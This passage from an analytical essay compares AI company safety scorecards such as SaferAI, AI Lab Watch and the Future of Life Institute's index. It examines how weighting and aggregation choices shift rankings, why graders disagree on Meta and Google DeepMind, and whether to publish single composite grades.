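Equal weights also don't give the dimensions equal influence on the ranking, because a dimension affects the ranking more when companies' scores on it differ more. Governance scores range from 7% to 49%, while scores for risk analysis and evaluation range only from 5% to 28%.

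Either Anthropic or OpenAI would come first however SaferAI weighted the four dimensions, because OpenAI outscores every company except Anthropic and G42 on all four, and Anthropic outscores G42 on all four. The middle of the table depends much more on how the scores are combined. Microsoft is sixth on the published average but ties for ninth if companies are ranked by their weakest dimension, because it scored 7% for risk identification.

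The weights inside each dimension matter too, because a criterion can lose weight simply by being in a group that the designers divided more finely. Under the weights in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), the indicator file that appears to reproduce SaferAI's scores, covering the known risks in the research literature counts for 5% of the total, while the expertise of the internal team that searches for unknown risks counts for about 1%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would count for about 1.5%.

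### Meta and Google DeepMind

Graders disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind does better. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, while AI Lab Watch and every edition of the AI Safety Index in the table put Google DeepMind well ahead overall.

| Source | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, frameworks only | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, as Stelling and colleagues report it | 20% | 5% |
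| Future of Life Institute, July 2025, overall | 1.76 | 1.06 |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025, overall | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026, overall | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026, Safety Frameworks domain | C | C- |

Google DeepMind received 20% from both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, but the two scores are unrelated because SaferAI rated a document and AI Lab Watch rated the company's wider work on preventing catastrophe.

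Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement between rankings to this difference in scope. Meta's framework has firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. Other graders also credit safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. Stelling and colleagues therefore see the rankings as complementary.

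This explains the gap with AI Lab Watch well. One AI Lab Watch category is planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and AI is difficult to make safe. In a July 2025 copy of the table, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for this, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and the other four companies, including Meta and OpenAI, 0%. SaferAI has no criterion quite like it, so changing SaferAI's weights would not reproduce these scores.

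Scope also explains the overall gap in the index. Google DeepMind's letter grade is higher than Meta's in all six domains, so Google DeepMind would stay ahead however the institute weighted them. Reweighting would not change the order of the top four companies either. On the published letters, Anthropic is never below OpenAI in any domain, and OpenAI is never below Google DeepMind.

But the explanation doesn't cover the index's Safety Frameworks domain, where reviewers judged the frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI and still preferred Google DeepMind's to Meta's. This may be partly because they read newer versions. The weights are another likely reason. In SaferAI's scores, Meta leads on three dimensions and Google DeepMind leads only on risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted for about a third of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally,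 Google DeepMind would lead overall.

The index's reviewers choose their own weights, so one who cared most about treatment could have given it the most weight. Their praise fits this reading, since they praised Google DeepMind's security levels, which are part of treatment, and Meta's threat modelling, which is part of identification. They also faulted Meta for narrowing the risks it counts as in scope. But nobody can test how much the weights mattered, because reviewers gave one grade per domain and didn't have to state any weights.

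In the index's earlier indicator file, Meta was well ahead of Google DeepMind on risk identification overall. That lead came entirely from risk modelling, where the file's weights imply that Meta scored roughly 70%. Google DeepMind scored higher on known risks, 18% to 13%, and both companies scored zero on unknown risks.

On frameworks alone, the two companies score so closely that their order means little. SaferAI puts them one point apart, and a second team of scorers might typically move a company's total by 1 to 2.5 points. The index puts them one step apart on the letter scale. The rankings differ more on what the companies do beyond their frameworks.

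### One grade or several

People who build composite indicators, which combine many measurements into a single index, have argued for decades about whether to publish that index. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, quotes a description of the two sides. "Aggregators" think that a single index can capture something real and attracts the attention of journalists, and therefore of policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators without combining them, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary.

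The aggregators are right that a single grade gets more attention. eWeek put the index's top overall grade in its headline, and few news outlets would put 37 separate indicators in one. A single grade also makes it easier for a board to notice that its company has fallen behind a competitor.

The main drawback of a total is that it can hide a serious failing. SaferAI gives xAI and NVIDIA the same overall score of 16%, but xAI scored 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them, while NVIDIA scored 14% for both. xAI is much weaker at treating risks than at identifying them, so it needs different advice from NVIDIA. The OECD warns that composite indicators can disguise failings like this and make the right remedy harder to find if their construction isn't transparent. It recommends that readers be able to break a total down into its parts, which SaferAI's published scores allow.

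Another option is to limit how far strengths can offset weaknesses. GovAI's graders could cap each framework's overall grade at its credibility grade. The framework with two Fs and five As would then get an F. A cap works less well when most companies fail at least one domain. If the Future of Life Institute capped each company's overall grade at its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The other six would all get an F, which would hide the difference between Meta and Mistral.

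The handbook illustrates a milder approach with a United Nations index of countries' technology. That index takes the logarithm of the number of telephones and the amount of electricity used, so each further increase counts for less. A safety grader could do the same, so that raising a score from 10% to 25% earned more than raising it from 75% to 90%. This would reward companies for fixing their worst weaknesses without giving zero to any company that had one.

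The handbook also advises builders to test how much their results depend on the choice of indicators, weights and aggregation method. SaferAI could publish a range of ranks beside each score. Across the four rules in the table above, Anthropic would rank first or second, G42 third to fifth, and xAI seventh to eleventh.

AI Lab Watch's designer, Stein-Perlman (2025), doubted his own totals, writing in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information that more cautious designs would lose. Someone who had worked on the site's design added that scores help readers find where companies differ most. Another commenter asked what a score of 37% meant. SaferAI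 can answer that question for a single criterion by pointing to its scale and the quotation it scored, but the question is much harder to answer for a total.

If graders publish only the separate grades, readers can still add them up themselves. Alaga and colleagues expect readers to do this intuitively, with equal weights, and suggest that graders may need to provide their own method for turning the seven grades into one. Otherwise many readers would see two Fs and five As and conclude that the framework was fairly good.
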